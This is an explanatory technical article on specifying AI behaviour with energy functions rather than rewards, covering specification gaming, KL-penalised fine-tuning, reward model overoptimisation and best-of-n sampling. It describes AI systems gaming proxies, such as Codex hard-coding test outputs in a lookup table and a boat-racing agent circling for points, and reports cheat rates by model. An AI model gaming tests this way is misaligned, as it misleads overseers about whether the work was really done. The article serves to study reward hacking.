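# Specifying AI behaviour with energy functions instead of rewards

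## Rewards, energies and constraints

An objective function scores each output or action an AI system might produce, so that a computer can search for those with the best scores. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the score is usually a reward, which is higher for better behaviour and which training tries to increase. Other branches of machine learning use an energy, which is low for good behaviour and high for bad. The term comes from physics, where a ball left alone rolls to where its energy is lowest, and people who work with energy functions often picture them as terrain with the wanted behaviour in the valleys. Engineers have used energies to steer language models, image generators and planners, often adding constraints, which are conditions an output must meet rather than quantities to maximise.

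A reward or an energy usually stands in for something harder to write down. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has to move a mug without breaking it or anything else. The designer might program a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong place. That formula is the proxy, the reward or energy that the system works from. The true objective is what the designer wants, which is for the mug to be moved and everything to stay intact. Experimenters measure the true objective with a better evaluator, human judges or the real outcome.

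Specification gaming means doing well on a proxy while failing the true objective. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) uses a two-part test that is easier to apply, requiring that the action scores highly and that the model's developers or users did not intend it. Researchers also call specification gaming reward hacking, or overoptimisation when quality declines as a system optimises the proxy harder.

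Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the best-known case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They had trained a reinforcement learning agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players score by hitting targets along the route. The score doesn't directly reward progress round the course. The agent settled in a lagoon and turned in a wide circle, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. The learning algorithm worked properly, but the reward for hitting targets made going in circles the best strategy available, and Krakovna and colleagues trace the fault to that reward.

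An agent that goes in circles isn't necessarily gaming its reward, though. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) built a text version of a similar boat race, in which GPT-5-mini stepped on and off a single reward tile instead of going round the track. The prompts didn't include the goal, and the model's reward averaged 9.43 where about 50 was possible, so it was doing badly on the proxy too.

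*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner case from programming. It gave coding agents 30 large tasks, each with a written specification and visible tests that check features one at a time. A second, hidden set of tests checks the same features in combination, which the specification already requires. The pass rate on visible tests is the proxy, and the pass rate on hidden tests measures the true objective. When asked to write a C compiler, OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" identifies the program it has received and looks up the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

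Such blatant exploits were rare in the experiment. More often the agents wrote features that worked separately but broke when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. This kind of gap can reflect lack of skill as much as gaming. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap shrank by 26 percentage points on the database task but grew by 25 on the compiler task.

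AI models now differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Developers of such models all use reinforcement learning, so training with a reward evidently does not determine how much a system will cheat. These figures do not show whether an energy function would do better.

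### Changing the sign

Not if the sign is all that changes. Write r(y) for the reward of an output y, and define the energy as

E(y) = −r(y).

If the energy is the negative of the reward, the output with the lowest energy is the one with the highest reward. For methods that improve an output or a network step by step, a step that lowers the energy is the same step that raises the reward. A boat that circles a lagoon to maximise its score would therefore do the same if it minimised the negative of that score. Rudner and Toner treat "reward function", "cost function" and "loss function" as roughly equivalent names, though by convention designers maximise rewards and minimise the others.

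Theorems about rewards carry over to energies in the same way. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy "unhackable" if no change of behaviour can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. If the system may adopt any behaviour, including random mixtures of actions, a proxy is almost never unhackable. Either it must rank all behaviours exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two functions must be constant and therefore useless as a goal. The result still holds when both functions are negated to turn them into energies.

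*A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) gives the standard account of energy-based models. Such a model takes an observation X and a possible answer Y, and computes an energy E(Y, X) that measures how badly the two fit together. X might be the pixels of a photograph and Y a label such as "truck" or "animal". To answer, the model holds X fixed and looks for the Y with the lowest energy, which is equivalent to maximising a reward of −E(Y, X). Yann LeCun has since made energy minimisation central to a design for autonomous machines. In practice, energy-based systems behave differently from reward maximisers because of other design choices that often accompany the name. They may sample answers instead of taking the minimum, start from a base model, learn the energy from bad examples as well as good ones, and search at the time of use. Designers can make any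 of these choices with a reward as well, and many do.

### Three answers

A small example shows how much the first two choices matter. Suppose a base language model, before any steering, can give three answers to a question, with probabilities 0.900, 0.099 and 0.001. A learned evaluator supplies the proxy reward r and scores the answers 1, 2 and 8, but their true values are 1, 2 and 0. The third answer is therefore an exploit. Maximising r always picks it, and so does minimising the energy E = −r.

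Now let the system sample. The usual recipe, which LeCun and colleagues call the Gibbs distribution, gives each answer a probability proportional to

exp(−E(y) / T).

T is the temperature. As T falls towards zero, all the probability gathers on the lowest-energy answer, and sampling becomes minimisation. As T rises, the answers approach equal probability. Adding the same constant to every energy doesn't change the probabilities, because the constant cancels when they are rescaled to sum to one. Doubling every energy has the same effect as halving the temperature.

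Sampling alone hardly helps. With only the three energies, the exploit still comes up 99.7% of the time at temperature 1 and 93% at temperature 2, because its proxy advantage of six or seven points is too large for this much randomness to offset.

The base model makes the real difference. Multiply its probability for each answer, p₀(y), by the same exponential:

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(r(y) / T) = p₀(y) · exp(−E(y) / T).

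After rescaling, this is the tilted distribution. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty, which penalizes moving away from the base model, has the same target. The results look quite different here.

| Temperature | First answer | Second answer | Third answer (the exploit) | Mean proxy reward | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 (pure maximisation) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 8.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 39.7% | 11.9% | 48.4% | 4.51 | 0.63 |
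| 2 | 82.1% | 14.9% | 3.0% | 1.36 | 1.12 |
| Base model, no steering | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1.11 | 1.10 |

At temperature 1 the system looks four times better than the base model on the proxy but is actually a good deal worse. At temperature 2 it is slightly better on both measures. The base model makes the exploit 900 times less likely than the first answer, but the exploit's extra seven points of reward multiply its relative odds by exp(7/T), which is about 1,097 at temperature 1 and about 33 at temperature 2. The exploit therefore ends up slightly more likely than the first answer at temperature 1 and much less likely at temperature 2.

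This protection allows very little improvement. No temperature in the example raises the mean true value much above 1.12, even though one of the available answers is worth 2. The protection also depends on the size of the evaluator's error. If the evaluator had scored the exploit at 20 instead of 8, the exploit would take about 93% of the probability even at temperature 2. A base model limits exploitation of a proxy only when the proxy's errors are small compared with the temperature, or when the base model gives the exploit a very low probability.

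Turning energies into probabilities is harder in real systems than in the example with three answers. A program must add up an exponential term for every possible answer, and LeCun and colleagues point out that this sum is often impossible to compute when the answers are, say, all English sentences or all possible images. So a program meant to sample from a tilted distribution often only approximates it, and the approximation can favour the exploit more or less than the table suggests.

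### Adding energies together

A designer can combine energy functions by adding them. If one measures how clumsy a sentence is and another how rude, the designer can sum them and look for a sentence that is low on both. Adding energies multiplies the corresponding probability factors, since exp(−(E₁ + E₂)/T) equals exp(−E₁/T) times exp(−E₂/T), so an answer that scores very badly on either function becomes unlikely. The base model can also be treated as an energy term, because multiplying by p₀(y) is the same as adding −T·log p₀(y) to the energy. Answers that are improbable under the base model therefore start with a higher energy.

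LeCun and colleagues describe energies built as sums of this kind, in which each term involves only a few of the variables and acts as a soft constraint on them. Violating a soft constraint raises an answer's energy, but a large enough gain in other terms can offset the increase. A hard constraint is the extreme case, which assigns zero energy to answers that meet the condition and infinite energy to those that break it. Because exp(−∞) is zero, an answer that breaks the condition has zero probability at any temperature, however high its reward.

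Suppose the designer of the three-answer system learns about the exploit and adds a penalty of 5 to its energy. The total rises from −8 to −3, which is still below the second answer's −2, so a minimiser still picks the exploit. The penalty must exceed 6 to work. An infinite penalty rules out the exploit without any tuning. Plain minimisation then picks the second answer, whose true value of 2 is better than any result from the tilted distribution. Sampling at temperature 1 with the base model now gives a mean of 1.23.

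That is the strongest argument for constraints, but it relies on somebody knowing what to forbid. In one case that Krakovna and colleagues collected, a robot was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward measured the height of the red block's underside. The robot flipped the red block over. Ruling this out requires further conditions, such as that the red block's top is above its bottom and that it lines up with the blue block, and a designer can easily forget one. A constraint also needs a test that a computer can run, and that test is a proxy too. Codex's table, for example, came within 3% of meeting the seemingly strict constraint that "the program must pass the visible tests".

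Learned energies are hard to add because they have no fixed units. LeCun and colleagues warn that two models trained separately may use quite different scales, so when their energies are added, one may be too small to affect the result, much like the penalty of 5 above. Rewards have the same problem, since designers also combine them in weighted sums and have to choose the weights, and only the zero-or-infinity constraint avoids it.

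### Learning an energy from bad examples

A designer can write an energy function by hand or train a network to compute one. Training raises the question of what energy to assign to unwanted answers, which people who maximise rewards can more easily overlook.

Training has to lower the energy of correct answers and raise the energy of wrong ones. LeCun and colleagues explain that the obvious method, which only lowers the energy of correct answers, usually fails because many networks can satisfy it by giving every answer an energy of zero. A search for the lowest energy then can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. But training can't raise the energy of every wrong answer because, as LeCun and colleagues wrote on a slide the same year, "There are too many bad answers!"

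Methods differ in which wrong answers they push to higher energy. Some use what the tutorial calls the most offending incorrect answer, which is the wrong answer that currently has the lowest energy. They penalise the network until the correct answer's energy is lower by a set margin. Others raise the energy of every wrong answer in proportion to its current probability under the model. This again requires the sum that is impossible to compute, so the programmer has to approximate it.

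The first approach is especially interesting for specification gaming, because an exploit is a wrong answer with very low energy. This kind of training searches for exploits and corrects them one by one. In the three-answer example, it would immediately find the third answer and raise its energy. But it corrects only the mistakes its search finds, so a more powerful search run on the finished energy function may find exploits that training missed.

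Reward models are trained in a similar way. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which people compare pairs of responses and a network learns to predict which one they prefer. This also raises the score of one answer and lowers the score of the other. The usual formula for such comparisons is the log loss from the 2006 tutorial, with the sign of the score reversed. The two approaches differ in where the worse answer comes from. In a pair of ordinary responses, it may be only slightly worse, and it may not resemble anything that a hard search would find. Wang and colleagues argue that strong optimisation drives a model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the evaluator is least reliable as a proxy.

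### Searching at use

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the search happens during training. The system tries actions, the reward changes its weights, and afterwards it acts without using the reward. LeCun and colleagues distinguish two minimisations. Training minimises a loss, which measures how good the energy function is. Answering a question minimises the energy itself with the weights fixed, so each new question requires a new search. When the search operates on a trained model's outputs without changing its weights, it is a form of inference-time steering.

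Moving the search out of training avoids a known danger, which is that reinforcement learning can make a model more likely to game its objectives. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, using eight settings in which a model could score highly by doing something unintended. Gaming rose in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%. The smallest rise was in a pair whose earlier model had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models, and without that pair the minimum was 56%. The increase was much larger on coding tasks, which resemble the training, but it also appeared on other tasks. The cause is unclear, but the models may have learned specific exploits during training or acquired a general style of reasoning that leads to exploits. In either case the effect is stored in the weights, so it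 persists in tasks where that reward no longer applies. A search run when the model is used doesn't change the weights, and a designer who finds a flaw in the energy can correct it without retraining the model.

But the search can still find the flaw, and it gets a new chance with every question. The C compiler illustrates this, because Zhao and colleagues trained no models for their experiment. A search program called AIDE ran around Codex, kept several versions of the code, and developed whichever scored best on the visible tests. Earlier in the run, Codex had written a genuine compiler, 7,900 lines long, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE discarded it for the lookup table. Codex's own training may have inclined it to write the cheat, but the proxy score led the search to choose it over the genuine compiler. Across the agents in the experiment, the gap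 between visible and hidden scores never closed with longer searches, and the worst cases often got worse.

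## Fine-tuning a language model with a KL penalty

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model learns to write answers that score highly with a reward model trained on human preferences. The training usually includes a KL penalty, which makes the ideal result the tilted distribution instead of the highest-scoring answer. RLHF is therefore already a way of sampling from an energy function.

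Without the KL penalty, the model that maximises reward puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, or on several texts if they tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Researchers have seen milder forms in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation, where models trained only on reward became repetitive and less fluent. Collapse is a separate problem from specification gaming because it would matter even if the reward were perfect. A language model should be able to write more than one text, even if one really is the best.

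### Deriving the tilted distribution

Let p₀(y) be the probability that the base model writes a text y, p(y) the probability that the model in training writes it, and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − T · KL(p, p₀),

where the sum runs over all possible texts. T sets the price of moving away from the base model, and it turns out to be the temperature. (Most papers write β.) The KL divergence is the average log ratio of the new probabilities to the old ones:

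KL(p, p₀) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / p₀(y) ).

Both parts of J are averages over the same p(y), so they fit into one sum:

J(p) = Σ p(y) [ r(y) − T log( p(y) / p₀(y) ) ].

Now take out a factor of −T and move the reward inside the logarithm, using the fact that r(y)/T is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/T):

J(p) = −T Σ p(y) log( p(y) / [ p₀(y) exp(r(y)/T) ] ).

The expression in square brackets is the tilted distribution before rescaling. Call its sum over all texts Z, so that the tilted distribution is p\*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/T) / Z. Substituting Z · p\*(y) for the brackets gives

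J(p) = T log Z − T · KL(p, p\*).

Z depends on the base model, the reward and the temperature, but not on p, so training can't change the first term. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. J is therefore largest when p equals p\*, and any change that raises J brings the model closer to p\*. In *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, Tan and Hong (2025) state the exact identity that a model's J falls short of the maximum by T times its KL divergence from p\*.

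The KL penalty measures the model's divergence from the base model, while the final formula measures its divergence from the target. A model trained this way samples outputs instead of minimising energy, and the penalty keeps it close to the base model. The search takes place during training, and the proxy is a learned reward model.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues argue that this procedure is better understood as Bayesian updating, in which someone starts with a set of probabilities and revises them in the light of evidence. Suppose r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Then exp(r(y)) is that probability itself, and Bayes' rule gives

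P(y, given that it is inoffensive) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)) / P(inoffensive).

This is the tilted distribution at temperature 1. Z is now the probability that a text from the base model is inoffensive. Other temperatures give the evidence more or less weight. A neural network usually can't represent the updated distribution exactly, so we train it to approximate that distribution as closely as it can. Statisticians call this variational inference.

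Korbak and colleagues give two reasons not to call this kind of fine-tuning reward maximisation. First, maximising reward without the KL term makes the model collapse. Second, some methods that minimise a divergence from a target distribution get comparable results without being equivalent to reinforcement learning. They conclude that the divergence accounts for RLHF's success, and *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) goes on to treat RLHF as a special case of matching a distribution. This view also separates the choice of target from the method of reaching it, so a developer could aim for a similar target without any training, for instance by discarding unacceptable texts and drawing new ones.

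This explains well why fine-tuned models stay fluent and varied, but it doesn't show that they do what people want. The evidence for the update is the reward model's score, which can be wrong. If the reward model rates a cleverly worded insult as almost certainly inoffensive, Bayes' rule makes the insult more likely. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model is always a proxy and that a language model can learn to exploit inputs that fool it. Better inference doesn't help, since it only brings the language model closer to a flawed target. In the three-answer example, perfect sampling at temperature 1 still produced the exploit almost half the time.

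### Proxy scores and gold scores

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much harm such errors do. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimised GPT-3 models against each proxy with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

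With both methods, the gold reward first rose and then fell as the optimisation continued. Gao and colleagues plotted it against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and found that two simple curves fitted well:

best-of-n: gold reward = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d (α − β log d)

α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to the starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

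Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores took longer to fall. More training data also helped, although proxies with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation because it was better to begin with, but it exploited the proxy no more than a smaller one did.

Most of Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When they added penalties of various strengths, the penalised models had higher proxy rewards at a given KL divergence than the unpenalised ones, but the same gold rewards. The penalty affected the gold reward in the same way as stopping the training early. They warned that this finding could depend heavily on the training settings. Their algorithm also discourages large changes between updates, so even the runs without a penalty were somewhat constrained.

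The experiment does not account for any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want. It is also four years old. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and cautioned that the curves might not hold for more capable ones. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

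Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how far a model should move for a given amount of preference data. In their theory, the gold rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most K, the expected gain in gold reward can't exceed

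σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2qM) } ),

where q is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain can grow with the square root of the divergence, as Gao and colleagues had found for the early part of training, but only until K reaches roughly the logarithm of the amount of data. After that, moving further from the base model brings no benefit and may do harm. Data is a slow remedy, too, because doubling the data-limited ceiling means raising the number of comparisons to about its fourth power.

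Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward closely followed the square root of log M, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted about as well. The same pattern held when they replaced best-of-n with a close approximation to the tilted distribution, which they made by reweighting 8,192 sampled answers per prompt. So the proxy's data limits the gain even when a system samples from the tilted distribution almost perfectly.

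### Why the penalty resembles early stopping

Tan and Hong's energy-based analysis suggests why a penalty would work like early stopping. They study an idealised training run in which the model can represent any distribution and every update follows the steepest path, allowing for the geometry of probabilities. After training for a time t, the model's distribution is

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp( r(y) · (1 − e^(−Tt)) / T ).

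This is a tilted distribution at every moment. At the start, the factor multiplying the reward is zero, which gives the base model. The factor then climbs towards 1/T, so training in effect cools the model from an infinite temperature down to T. Without a penalty, the factor is simply t, and the temperature falls towards zero as training continues. Both kinds of run pass through the same distributions, so stopping an unpenalised run at t = 1/T gives exactly the model that a penalty of strength T would eventually produce.

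If training followed the ideal path, models trained with and without the penalty would have equal proxy rewards at equal divergence, but Gao and colleagues found higher proxy rewards with the penalty. The formula does account for their main result, that the gold reward depended only on the divergence.

When the reward is pass-or-fail, as it often is for mathematics and programming, the formula multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, whether the answer is a real solution or a cheat. The ratio between the two therefore stays the same as in the base model. Suppose the base model solves a problem honestly 10% of the time, cheats successfully 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. If training raises its pass rate to almost 100%, it will cheat about 9% of the time. The KL penalty prevents the cheat from crowding out the honest solution, but it doesn't make the cheat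 any less common among passing answers.

Tan and Hong also analyse models that repeatedly revise their own answers. They prove, under assumptions about the reward and the base model, that the answers settle into a stable distribution that favours low energies. They take low energy to mean high quality and don't consider proxy errors, but the proof would work just as well for a proxy that gave its lowest energy to an exploit. Repeated revision would then tend to lead to that exploit.

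### Delayed gaming in image generators

Recent work on image generators has found similar results. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) used reinforcement learning to fine-tune diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. One reward checked whether a picture contained the objects in the prompt. The models learned to produce the objects with repetitive layouts and little or no background. Rewards based on human preferences led instead to a few recurring styles and colours.

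A KL penalty slowed the growth of the reward. But once the penalised runs reached about the same reward as the unpenalised runs, their pictures showed similar faults, and Liang and colleagues concluded that the penalty mainly delays the gaming. They judged the pictures by eye, without a separate gold score. Training on the object check and a human-preference reward together gave richer scenes and delayed the shortcuts further. With enough training the shortcuts could still take over, so Liang and colleagues still recommend early stopping.

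Other studies are more favourable to the penalty. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) found that an adaptive KL penalty reduced the number of blank white backgrounds while rewards stayed high. In *iADD* (2026), a penalised model resisted gaming better, but performed worse than the paper's own method, which has no KL penalty. The studies may disagree partly because they hold different things equal. After the same amount of training, a penalised model has usually moved less from its starting point, and that alone will make it look better. Comparing models with equal rewards, as Liang and colleagues did, is a fairer test of whether the penalty makes a given reward safer to reach.

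A uniform penalty also holds back improvements that the proxy scores correctly. *GARDO* (2025) therefore applies the penalty only to pictures for which the proxy's score is uncertain. It also replaces the reference model from time to time with a more recent version, because a fixed one slows training more and more. However, once the reference model has been replaced, the penalty no longer limits the total distance from the original model.

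### Heavy and light tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some proxies are unsafe however strong the penalty is. They write the proxy reward as the sum of the true value and an error. The outcome depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. An error has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds a threshold t falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as 1/t³ does, and a light tail if the probability falls at least as fast as some exponential, as it does for a bell curve.

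Take a base model with heavy-tailed rewards and choose a very high threshold t. Now change the model so that it produces rewards above t with probability c/t, for some fixed number c. Each of these outputs is worth more than t, so together they raise the average reward by at least about c, however high the threshold. If F(t) is the base model's probability of exceeding t, the KL cost is roughly

(c/t) · log( (c/t) / F(t) ).

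With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence needed shrinks towards zero as t rises. The table shows the KL divergence needed to raise the average reward by at least about 10, for one heavy tail and one light tail. It is measured in nats, the unit used when the logarithms are natural.

| Threshold t | How often the new model exceeds it | KL cost if F(t) = 1/t³ (heavy) | KL cost if F(t) = e^(−t) (light) |
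|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, a model can behave almost exactly like the base model, produce a vastly overrated answer once in 100,000 attempts, and get a large average reward with almost no KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that this carries over to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text. If the true value has a light tail, it can barely change when the divergence is close to zero. A model can therefore have an arbitrarily high proxy reward while its true value is no better than the base model's. The derivation of the tilted distribution also fails here, because Z is infinite at every temperature. A language model with a limited text length has only finitely many outputs, so neither quantity can really be infinite, but the problem can still arise in practice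 if the tail looks heavy across the range of rewards that the outputs can reach.

Training could produce these models, but Kwa and colleagues don't claim that it always will. A bounded reward rules them out, though a model that successfully cheats on a pass-or-fail test can still receive the maximum reward. Bounding the reward can also create a new error. For example, a trading system with bounded rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

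If the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails, weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit, provided the true value has no upper bound.

Kwa and colleagues found the same divide when they replaced the penalty with a cut-off, keeping only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. This is both a constraint on the energy and Bayesian conditioning on a high score. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually returns the average true value to the base model's level, since nearly all the outputs that pass do so because of huge errors. If the error's tail is instead lighter than any exponential, the average true value rises without limit.

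To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random sequences of word fragments and 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The scores mostly looked like bell curves, which have light tails, although Starling's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. They also ran an automatic search for inputs with unusually high rewards. The highest-scoring input they found scored only modestly better than ordinary text, and the chatbot would almost never have written it. A model that produced it 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

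The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and a light-tailed reward makes a light-tailed error likely but not certain. Still, if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, optimisation should keep improving the true value, but Gao and colleagues saw it decline. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true value. They give an example in which true values follow a bell curve centred on zero, answers with true values between −1 and 1 receive large random errors, and the proxy scores all other answers without error. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. Yet almost all of the highest proxy scores go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, because excellent answers are much rarer than these.

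## Choosing the best of several samples

Best-of-n steers a language model without training it. Each time the model is used, the method draws n answers from the base model and returns the one that the proxy scores highest, so it searches only among answers that the base model has just written.

In the three-answer example, the exploit wins whenever it turns up among the n draws.

| Samples (n) | First answer | Second answer | Third answer (the exploit) | Mean proxy reward | Mean true value |
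|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 34.9% | 64.1% | 1.0% | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| 38 | 1.8% | 94.4% | 3.7% | 2.21 | 1.91 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 90.5% | 9.5% | 2.57 | 1.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 36.8% | 63.2% | 5.79 | 0.74 |

The true value rises and then falls, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. It peaks at 1.91 with 38 samples, far above 1.12, the tilted distribution's best at any temperature. The tilted distribution depends on the size of each score, and the exploit's score leads by much more than the second answer's leads the first. A temperature low enough to favour the second answer over the first therefore also gives the exploit a substantial probability. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so the true values in the table would be the same if the evaluator had scored the exploit at 20,000 instead of 8.

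### The n-fold bound

A program can't choose an answer that it hasn't drawn. If the base model writes an answer with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n draws is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np.

Best-of-n can multiply the probability of any answer, or any class of answers, by at most n. An exploit with a base rate of 0.001 appears in at most about 9.5% of picks at n = 100, however badly the evaluator overrates it. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses the same factor of n to bound the effect of a flawed evaluator. Suppose the evaluator and the true reward disagree about which answer is better in a fraction ε of pairs drawn from the base model. Best-of-n's win rate against a base-model answer, as measured by the evaluator, can then exceed its true win rate by at most nε.

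The tilted distribution has no such limit. It can raise an answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the scores divided by the temperature (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*). The n-fold bound holds even when the errors are heavy-tailed, but it gives little protection once n is large compared with 1/p.

### Softer choices

Soft best-of-n also draws n answers, but picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/T). It approaches ordinary best-of-n as the temperature T falls towards zero, and a uniform choice among the n answers as T becomes very large. If T stays fixed while n grows, the result approaches the tilted distribution, because the sum over the sampled answers becomes a good estimate of the sum over all possible answers. The n-fold bound still applies. In the example, at temperature 1, the exploit has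 a 48.4% probability under the tilted distribution, but soft best-of-n with 100 samples returns it at most 9.5% of the time.

This method has two settings, n and T. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes best-of-Poisson, which has only one, μ. The program draws a whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one so that there is always at least one sample, and runs best-of-n with that many samples.

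To compare it with the tilted distribution, they replace each proxy score with its percentile u among the base model's answers, so that the base model's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. All n draws fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the answer that best-of-n returns has the density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging over the Poisson number of draws gives

(1 + μu) · exp(−μ(1 − u)).

The tilted distribution for these rewards is proportional to exp(u/T), so it has nearly the same shape as the best-of-Poisson distribution. Khalaf and colleagues matched μ and T to give equal average rewards and found that best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the base model was at most 0.007 nats larger than the tilted distribution's. With four samples on average, for instance, the divergences are 0.4946 nats for best-of-Poisson and 0.4939 for the tilted distribution. When the average rewards are equal, this difference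 is the KL divergence of best-of-Poisson from the tilted distribution, as derived in the previous section, so the two distributions are almost identical.

Khalaf and colleagues describe best-of-Poisson as an approximation to RLHF that needs no training. This holds only when the RLHF run uses percentiles as rewards, whereas reward models usually give raw scores.

### Where the true reward turns down

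Khalaf and colleagues define a hacking threshold as the setting beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising. Their example uses a true reward proportional to u¹²(1 − u) and scaled to a maximum of 1, where u is the proxy percentile. This reward rises until u is about 0.92, then drops to zero. Under best-of-n, the average true reward climbs from 0.19 with one sample to 0.68 with 12 or 13, then falls to 0.03 with 1,000.

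The paper's main theorem, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", is that as n or μ grows, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. The theorem covers best-of-n and best-of-Poisson but not soft best-of-n. The paper distinguishes four patterns by how the true reward changes with the proxy percentile at each end of the scale.

| Pattern | True reward at the lowest percentiles | True reward at the highest percentiles | Average true reward as n grows |
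|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rising | Rising | Rises throughout |
| Reward hacking | Rising | Falling | Rises, then falls |
| "Reward grokking" | Falling | Rising | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Falling | Falling | Falls throughout |

Despite its title, the theorem doesn't make gaming inevitable. A proxy that ranks answers correctly improves the true reward at every n.

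The theorem is also too strong as stated. It is meant to hold for any bounded true reward, but take

v(u) = 1 + u − 2u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰.

Under best-of-n this averages 1.33 with one sample, 1.35 with two, 0.64 with 60 and 0.93 with 1,000, rising, then falling, then rising again. It rises at both ends of the scale, so the table would predict steady improvement. The proof uses a result about averages of a fixed function, but the function averaged in the proof changes with n.

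The conclusion does hold if the true reward v(u) itself turns at most once as the percentile rises. The slope of the average true reward with respect to n is

∫₀¹ v′(u) · ln(1/u) · uⁿ du,

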